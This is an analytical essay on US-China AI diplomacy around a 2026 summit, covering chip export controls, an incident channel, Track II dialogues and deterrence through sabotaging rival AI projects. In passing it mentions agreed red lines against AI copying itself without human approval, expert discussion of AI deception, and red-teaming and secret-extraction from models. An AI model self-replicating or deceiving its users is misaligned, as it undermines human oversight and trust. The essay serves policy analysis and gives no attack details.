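On Monday, November 16, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI chips. Chinese companies that can't buy the best chips can rent time on them in data centers abroad. The new rule requires a US license for advanced American chips going to data centers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). Hawks in Congress had been demanding stricter controls since an alleged Chinese espionage case led Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to resign. Huang had done much to shape White House policy on China and AI.

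Bessent said that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a license, and that Chinese companies were ordering few because they wanted to build their own. He thought they were probably many years behind. The H200 license therefore gave China less than it might have, and the November rule took away some of the remote access to better chips that Chinese companies actually wanted.

Beijing didn't cancel the meeting. Ng writes that Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had never done for a foreign leader since taking power in 2012. In August 2022, by contrast, China suspended climate talks over Taiwan. American governments have tightened chip controls four weeks before Woodside, two weeks after Lima and three days before Shenzhen, and the leaders made some promise about AI each time. In practice, the two countries have kept AI risk separate from chips, at least when discussing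 general principles. When officials tried to discuss details at Geneva, chips got in the way.

Bessent defended this separation on CNBC, arguing that competition had nothing to do with the agreement on military decisions. But he also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were using to break into computers. China is unlikely to agree that its own models are the danger. A shared incident channel is meant to handle such attacks, so the two sides will need a way to discuss them without treating every report as an accusation.

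On the morning of the meeting, Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that governments had to manage very carefully. He added that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" and wouldn't allow it. The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı (2026) reports the word as "globalist" rather than "robust." If "globalist" is correct, he was objecting mainly to international rules, and his position leaves more room for domestic ones.

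Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) accurately contrasts the two leaders, but the contrast doesn't prove that Xi is more worried about AI. A country that is behind in a race has more to gain from rules that would slow the country ahead, and Xi can call for cooperation without giving anything up while Trump refuses it. At Geneva, China put chips ahead of technical talks on risk, which is a reason to be cautious about his words.

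Trump's position also limits what the dialogue can produce. Sharing test methods and reporting accidents are compatible with his view because neither restricts companies, but a joint limit on what developers may build is not. A common rule requiring developers to test their models before release might be possible if he were willing to call it something other than regulation.

### Was it the thaw or the alarm?

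The summit in Washington came at the end of a month of alarm about AI. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) recounts that a researcher at Anthropic resigned in protest over safety, while a senior colleague put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at 10 percent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI also slowed his company's work. On September 23, company leaders briefed the UN Security Council on the dangers, and OpenAI called that week for governments to set up secure channels to share information about threats. Two days later, the White House announced such a channel with China.

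This sequence seems to fit the shared-fear explanation. Nearly eleven months had passed since Busan with no formal dialogue on AI, so the thaw alone hadn't been enough. AI systems had improved quickly during that time, and both governments had more to fear from an accident than in 2024.

But governments usually prepare a state visit for months, and officials may have chosen its results before the alarm peaked. The New York dialogue came before the Security Council briefing and OpenAI's statement, so neither can have prompted it. The thaw also gave the two governments occasions to discuss AI. The dialogue took place within trade talks that existed because of the tariff war, and the announcement came at a summit that wouldn't have happened without the truce.

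It's also doubtful that the people who were frightened made the decisions. In September, Trump played down the need to slow AI development and told reporters in Ireland, "Whoever wins with AI wins." According to The Straits Times, he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. After the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev were themselves afraid, and they made concessions they had earlier refused. Trump and Xi have each described AI as a danger, but neither has given up anything in response to that danger.

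The earlier thaw doesn't show whether better relations or public alarm about AI led to official dialogue, because the two coincided. In 2023, AI researchers and company leaders publicly warned that AI might cause human extinction, and the Bletchley and Woodside summits took place late that year. Official dialogue on AI has begun twice, both times when relations were improving and public worry was high. There was none in the first half of 2025, when the tariff war was at its worst and governments were talking more about AI's economic promise than its risks. To separate the two explanations, we would need a period of great alarm and bad relations, and so far there hasn't been one.

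A reasonable guess is that the thaw made it possible for the two governments to talk, and that alarm about AI helped put it on the agenda. The same thaw did not revive climate cooperation, which supports this explanation. Trump dismisses climate change but accepts that AI has dangers, and American voters had also begun to worry about its dangers.

Neither cause has been strong enough to produce a commitment that requires sacrifice. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also see AI as important in their competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together." Company leaders face a similar problem. When Amodei announced his slowdown, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a serious risk to national security.

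### What could happen in Miami

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami. Tariffs are likely to dominate, because the trade truce expires on January 10, 2027, and the two sides haven't completed their planned tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy in Washington, told Ng that farm trade is easier to advance than AI or chips, and that starting with it might build trust for the rest.

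That order risks leaving the AI work dependent on the truce. If the truce collapsed in January, the same officials would be fighting over tariffs and would have less time, and perhaps less permission, to discuss incidents. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge." An incident channel is most useful when there is a problem, so it would help if each side had trained staff in place before one arises, with written instructions and authority to call without asking either president.

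## Can rivals cooperate on AI without a wider détente?

The AI dialogue between Washington and Beijing grew out of the truce in their tariff war and could end with it. Whether the dialogue can outlast the truce depends partly on how the two governments organize their cooperation. Jones compares three ways to deal with a rival on a shared danger: handle the danger separately from other disputes, press the rival through a coalition, or make agreements that rely on verification rather than trust. He discusses problems such as disease and climate change, not AI, but all three approaches can be applied to AI.

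### Separate tracks

Jones's example of separate tracks is Yitzhak Rabin, the Israeli prime minister who promised to fight terrorism as if there were no peace process and to pursue peace as if there were no terrorism. If the United States and China took this approach to AI, they would discuss runaway AI agents as if they weren't competing over chips.

Cooperation without a wider détente is harder on AI than on disease, because the same AI systems that pose risks also give countries an advantage. Smallpox vaccine didn't help either superpower in the arms race, but a more reliable AI model is also more useful to an army. AI that finds unknown flaws in software would be dangerous in the hands of criminals, but the American and Chinese governments want it too. Werbach points out in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (2025) that neither is likely to give it up.

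A separate track therefore suits dangers that neither government wants to use, such as accidents and attacks by terrorists. For example, the United States and Russia shared intelligence to help shut down the nuclear smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan. But Jones expects great powers to join forces against cybercriminals only if the criminals work from a small country or without serious help from a strong one. If Washington thought Russian intelligence was behind a gang, it would treat an attack as a military matter. It may be hard to tell whether a government is behind an attack that uses AI, because almost all Chinese models are free to download and criminals anywhere could use one without Beijing knowing.

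Jones also warns that other countries won't accept rules that Washington and Beijing write alone. This is less of a problem for AI than for climate change, since American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models. It becomes a problem once an agreement covers hardware, because Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips and a Dutch company makes the most important machines for producing them.

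### Coalition pressure

The United States could instead agree on rules with friendly countries first. Jones imagines a "race to the top" in which democracies develop technology together under strict transparency rules, putting China at a disadvantage if it stays outside. For AI, such a coalition could require every model to pass common safety tests before banks and hospitals in member countries could buy it. Chinese companies would have to pass the same tests to sell to those customers, much as Chinese steelmakers now face the European carbon charge. But the rule would have less effect on models that anyone can download.

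Jones's doubts about American reliability also apply to AI. In February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, which China and 60 other countries and blocs signed, according to China Focus. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its two most capable models, and the company withdrew them. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that by mid-July Washington had lifted the controls on one model but still limited the stronger one to approved American users. An ally that had planned its computer security around these models would have reason to hesitate before joining an American coalition.

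A narrower coalition already exists. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found many unknown software flaws, and gave selected organizations access to strengthen their defenses. By July the coalition included 150 organizations in 15 countries, but none in China, and Anthropic had turned down a request from a Chinese think tank. The arrangement protects its members without requiring anything from Beijing, but it leaves Chinese banks more exposed, and a failure at those banks could spread.

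### Agreements that assume distrust

Jones prefers to start by assuming that every party will be tempted to cheat. Cheating by one government gives the others a political reason to cheat too. Credible monitoring helps by deterring violations and by letting a government show its own public that the rival is complying.

He describes a fallback that Thomas Wright and Colin Kahl proposed for disease. The WHO would monitor outbreaks everywhere, and if a country hid one, a large coalition could close its borders to that country. In an AI version, governments might report serious accidents and let inspectors count the chips in large data centers. Countries that refused would lose access to the coalition's chips and cloud services.

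Counting chips may work for only a limited time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the most advanced AI may continue to need large computing centers, which are relatively easy to monitor, but they warn that more efficient algorithms could let developers build dangerous systems with less computing power. If a dangerous model took 100,000 chips to train today and better algorithms cut that number by two-thirds each year, about 3,700 chips would be enough after three years. Inspectors would then have to find every site with at least 3,700 chips, and there would be far more of those than sites with 100,000.

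Enforcement is also difficult. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find few concrete proposals for it and suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point. But since the 2025 tariff war, both governments know that China can retaliate against sanctions by withholding rare earths.

### Helping a rival with nuclear safety

Verification doesn't help a rival prevent an accident. Jeffrey Ding studied when such help is possible in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). He used archives and interviews to compare four cases in which American experts considered sharing nuclear safety and security technology:

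- **Soviet Union, 1960s.** The United States was fitting some of its weapons with coded locks, so that nobody could arm them without the code. In December 1962, a senior Defense Department official, John McNaughton, described the idea in a public speech, partly so that Moscow would hear about it. The early locks were fairly simple, and Soviet engineers could develop their own.
- **China, 1990s.** Chinese experts wanted help with similar locks. By then the American versions were more complex and closely tied to the design of the warhead, so detailed help risked revealing secrets. Washington declined.
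- **Russia, 1990s.** Scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories visited each other and worked together for years on protecting warheads and nuclear material.
- **Pakistan, after September 2001.** The United States paid for equipment and training to guard Pakistan's weapons but did not share its advanced locks. Pakistani officials worried that American devices might contain a hidden switch that could disable their weapons.

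Ding concludes that the complexity of the technology matters as well as the politics. A general description may be enough to share a simple device, but a complex one depends on know-how that engineers can't easily write down, so they have to work together closely, which takes trust.

Four cases are too few to fully separate the effects of complexity from those of politics. The deepest cooperation was with Russia in the 1990s, when relations were closer to rapprochement than to détente and Moscow badly needed money. But McNaughton's speech came only weeks after the Cuban missile crisis, which suggests that a government can pass on a simple safety idea even when relations are terrible. According to Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization, Ding is now studying how cooperation affected China's handling of risk in nuclear power, synthetic biology and space technology, to look for conditions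 that would also help with AI.

Some AI safety ideas are as easy to share as the early locks. A researcher can publish a test for whether a model is deceiving its users, and a laboratory in Shanghai can run it the next day. But protecting a training center from spies, or judging whether an unfamiliar model is safe, takes experience that a paper can't fully convey. Teaching these skills to a rival's engineers would also show them how one's own systems work.

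### Which safety research can rivals share?

Sharing a safety method may strengthen a rival even without theft. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers is a common way to make it behave well. The technique began partly as safety research, but it also made chatbots useful enough to sell. An army would value it too, because soldiers need systems that follow instructions.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) considers whether joint work would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. It concludes that research on verification and shared protocols may be suitable. A shared form for reporting accidents, for example, would reveal almost nothing about how to build a better model. A method for proving how many chips a data center contains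 would be useful to both sides only if both trusted it, so they would have good reason to develop it together. Using such a method is riskier than developing it, because an inspection might reveal sensitive information.

Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, would keep two dangerous kinds of information out of official talks, the details of tests for biological weapons and the tricks for extracting secrets from a model. He thinks the US and China could still discuss how to organize a "red team," a group that tries to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem. He also wants the US government to involve AI companies, since they know best which details would reveal trade secrets, but to remember that they have their own interests.

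Researchers disagree about which AI safety methods rivals should share. MacCarthy and Schonander would let governments exchange methods for keeping models within safe environments and for alignment, which means making AI do what its users intend. Under the standard used by Bucknall and colleagues, governments would need to be careful about sharing some of these methods, because better alignment can make a rival's AI more capable in practice.

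Joint operations can have side effects too. The Chinese navy joined an international effort against pirates in the Indian Ocean in the 2000s. The pirates were a common enemy, but Jones reports that the US Navy increasingly believes China used the patrols to learn how to operate far from home.

Cooperation may also be harmful. Werbach suggests that Washington and Beijing could find common ground on government use of AI, including facial recognition, and might jointly oppose international limits on it. Many people would consider the result dangerous.

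### Narrow talks or a grand bargain?

In a Brookings Institution essay, MacCarthy and Schonander say they want governments to use official talks to exchange technical practices, not to negotiate. Each government would explain how it tests models and reduces risks, and neither would make its own precautions depend on the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander point to the 2024 pledge on human control of nuclear weapons. In their account, both governments already thought the policy wise, so they negotiated only when and how to announce it.

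They would keep export controls, limits on downloadable models and Chinese access to the best American models out of the talks. They also reject a proposal by Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, for agreements placing some constraints on both countries' AI. In July they thought even a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines was too much to expect from the next round of talks. Ten weeks later the two governments agreed to set up an incident channel but have not published any red lines to go with it.

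Singer also wants narrow talks. He rejects "chips for safety," in which the United States would relax export controls in return for Chinese promises on AI safety, and he thinks a broad détente in AI competition is neither realistic nor desirable. He is still more hopeful than he would have been in 2024, because China has begun to invest more in safety. For example, Shanghai AI Lab ran its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark said the results resembled his company's.

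Some Chinese analysts don't think chips can be kept out of the relationship so easily. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a Fudan University paper by three research assistants at an AI governance center, calls the chip issue the most practical and easily verified test of sincerity in the AI dialogue. It reports that by May Washington had approved H200 sales to about ten Chinese companies, up to 75,000 chips each. But the US government would take a share of the revenue, and the chips would first have to pass through the United States for testing. Chinese officials worry about tampering, much as Pakistani officials worried about a hidden switch. In the paper's view, Beijing is unlikely to accept such conditional approval as a substitute for fair market access.

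The case for trading chips for safety depends on how much the chips are worth to each side. Suppose the United States would gain 3 units of benefit from a serious testing agreement, while China would lose 1 because it would have to restrain its companies. China refuses that agreement on its own. Now suppose the United States also offers to ease its chip controls, which is worth 5 to China. If the United States loses 2 by easing them, the package leaves it with a net gain of 1 and China with a net gain of 4, so both should accept. If the United States loses 4 by easing them, it is worse off overall and refuses.

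Singer and McGuire evidently think Washington would lose a lot by easing the controls. In the Foreign Affairs essay *The Case for a Grand Bargain Between America and China* (Wu, 2025), Wu Xinbo of Fudan University argues that the controls have already backfired by reducing American sales and pushing China to develop its own technology. If he is right, Washington would lose little by easing them, but Beijing would also have less reason to accept the trade because it would need American chips less. Chinese companies supplied more than 41 percent of the AI accelerator chips shipped in China in 2025, according to the Fudan center. If American chips were eventually worth only 0.5 to China in the example, offering them wouldn't compensate Beijing for the testing agreement.

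Wu's bargain goes far beyond AI. He mentions AI only briefly, as one subject for talks alongside nuclear weapons, space and cyberattacks. He would begin with the economy. China would buy more American goods and relax its limits on rare earths, while the United States would loosen export controls and take civilian companies such as Huawei off its blacklist. The trust this created would support harder negotiations. Washington would restrain Taiwan from moving toward independence and reduce American patrols near China's coast, and Beijing would reduce its military activity around Taiwan and avoid using force to expand its control in the South China Sea.

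A decade earlier, the American scholar Glaser (2015) proposed a different bargain. The United States would end its commitment to defend Taiwan, and in return China would settle its maritime disputes peacefully and officially accept a long-term American military role in East Asia. He judged this the best option, though only narrowly. Glaser and Wu would both offer China something on Taiwan and call for restraint at sea, but Glaser wants Beijing to accept the American military presence, while Wu wants Washington to scale back some of its operations.

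A successful bargain would make almost every kind of AI cooperation easier. But waiting for a settlement over Taiwan might delay an AI agreement for decades, and the terms of that settlement might harm Taiwan. Events in 2026 roughly followed the order Wu proposed, with trade first. The trade talks created a place to discuss AI, but so far they have not led to a settlement of the larger disputes.

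Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University is closer to the American proposals for narrow talks. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026), Sun recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as how to classify risks, and says that persistent distrust and verification problems make deeper military cooperation difficult for now. He would ask Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle of human control over nuclear weapons. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, so he proposes that experts break these systems into steps and work out where AI is too dangerous to use. In another essay, *Great Power Rivalry, Shared Responsibilities*, Sun describes this sort of cooperation as "functional rather than ideological." It would require neither shared values nor a return to the broad engagement of earlier decades.

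### The unofficial dialogues

Official AI talks were frozen after the 2024 Geneva meeting, but experts continued to meet. Diplomats call these meetings Track II because the participants don't formally represent their governments. Yaqi Li's essay for China Focus describes several of them.

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University started a dialogue on AI and security in October 2019. Funded by private foundations, it held twelve rounds through the pandemic, a trade war and two changes of US president. Its most tangible product is a glossary, first published in August 2024, that gives American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. Such definitions matter because the two governments now have an incident channel on paper but no public definition of an AI incident.

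The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a separate series of meetings between leading scientists, held five sessions in Britain, China and Italy between October 2023 and early 2026. In Beijing in March 2024, participants from both countries agreed on five red lines that AI should not cross, including copying itself without human approval and helping to develop weapons. At a session in Shanghai in July 2025, they discussed deception by AI systems. That year, 88 people from 11 countries signed the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for safety research.

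Li argues that this cooperation survived because the technical risks are shared, no international scientific body was assessing them, and many of the researchers already knew each other. The second reason is weaker now that the United Nations has created a panel on AI. Another explanation is that officials had little reason to stop the experts, who gave up nothing that either government valued. A joint project that required American companies to open their models to Chinese inspectors would be a harder test of cooperation.

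The dialogues have had limited influence on policy. In the United States, according to Li, the people who attend them and those who advise Congress on competition with China are in largely separate professional circles. No formal process carries the glossary's definitions to the government agency that writes technical standards. Chinese researchers usually work closer to the state, which helps them reach officials but leaves foreign colleagues unsure whether they are hearing an independent opinion.

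Li thought an official framework for AI cooperation might not appear during Trump's presidency, but the two governments announced one in September 2026. The experts may have made that easier by preparing ideas, as the Pugwash scientists did for Gorbachev, but there is no public evidence that they caused it.

### Deterrence

A government can also try to restrain a rival's AI program by threatening to damage it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call this "mutual assured AI malfunction," or MAIM. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could attack without being destroyed. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe MAIM, a country that tried to build superintelligent AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, attack its computers or, as a last resort, bomb the data center. If every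 power expected this, none would try to build superintelligent AI.

Deterrence requires no goodwill, but it may not remove the need for détente, because it requires governments to hold similar beliefs. Each must think that its rival fears advanced AI enough to attack, and must know roughly what the other is building. A government that wrongly believed a secret project was close to success might fire missiles at an ordinary data center.

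MAIM also requires data centers to remain vulnerable, much as the ABM Treaty kept the superpowers vulnerable to each other's missiles. But AI companies are under pressure to improve their security against theft. If they became very good at stopping spies and hackers, the only remaining threat would be a military strike, which could lead to nuclear war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that bombing large data centers wouldn't stop progress in algorithms, so deterrence would probably delay dangerous AI rather than prevent it.

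They compare racing and restraint in payoff tables. The first column below shows the prisoner's dilemma they attribute to supporters of racing. They then lower the payoff for both countries racing, because a race is dangerous, and the payoff for racing alone, because the winner might not be able to dominate the loser. Finally, they raise the payoff for mutual restraint because cooperation and deterrence could make it safer.

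| What happens | Supporters of racing | After the two reductions | With cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle column, racing is still as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. Their case against racing therefore depends heavily on the last change, from 3 to 5, and thus on whether cooperation can work.

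With the final payoffs, a country's best choice depends on the probability *q* it assigns to the rival holding back. Restraint is worth 5*q* and racing is worth 1 + 2*q*, so restraint is better when *q* is above one-third. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend the numbers only to rank the outcomes, so the exact threshold doesn't mean much. But the calculation shows how verification could replace some trust. If monitoring gave a country enough warning to raise its payoff from 0 to 0.5 when only the rival races, restraint would be better when *q* is above one-fifth.

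Deterrence could help cooperation by giving scientists time to make AI safer and diplomats time to negotiate. But it could also ruin cooperation. If an American data center failed because of an ordinary software fault while China was known to be threatening sabotage, American officials might assume an attack and not believe a Chinese denial over the incident channel. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider cooperation promising under a wide range of conditions but remain undecided about deterrence.

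### How much trust does each step need?

The table ranks some possible steps by what each government would have to risk. The ranking is a judgment based on the cases above and on the US-Soviet record.

| Step | What each government risks | Relations it probably needs |
|---|---|---|
| Define terms and publish general test methods | Very little | Bad relations are enough |
| Extend the pledge on human control of nuclear weapons | Little, since nobody can check it | Bad relations may be enough |
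| Warn the other side of an accident | Embarrassment, and some information about its systems | A working channel and a little trust |
| Develop verification methods together | Some technical knowledge | Permission for scientists to meet |
| Let inspectors count chips | The location and size of its computing centers | A thaw |
| Let the rival test unreleased models | Theft of valuable secrets | A deep and lasting thaw |
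| Limit how capable AI may become | A possible lead in a decisive technology | A thaw and strong verification |

The steps near the top don't require a wider détente, although a thaw makes them easier to begin. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency. Officials can form that habit by exchanging harmless information, as the operators of the Moscow hotline do when they send test messages.

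Jones's preference for verified agreements applies mainly to the lower half of the table, where the Cold War offers less evidence that rivals can cooperate without détente. Verification allowed American and Soviet leaders to limit their arsenals without trusting each other, but they signed all those treaties during thaws. Limits on AI would require at least as much from Washington and Beijing, since a hidden model is harder to find than a missile silo and might matter more. After a frightening accident, leaders might accept limits even while relations were bad, but they would still need a way to check compliance.

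Scientists can start working now on ways to verify an AI agreement. American satellites were photographing Soviet missile sites by the early 1960s, about a decade before SALT I relied on them to check compliance. Nobody yet has an equally dependable way to confirm what a data center is training without exposing the model, and developing one could take years.
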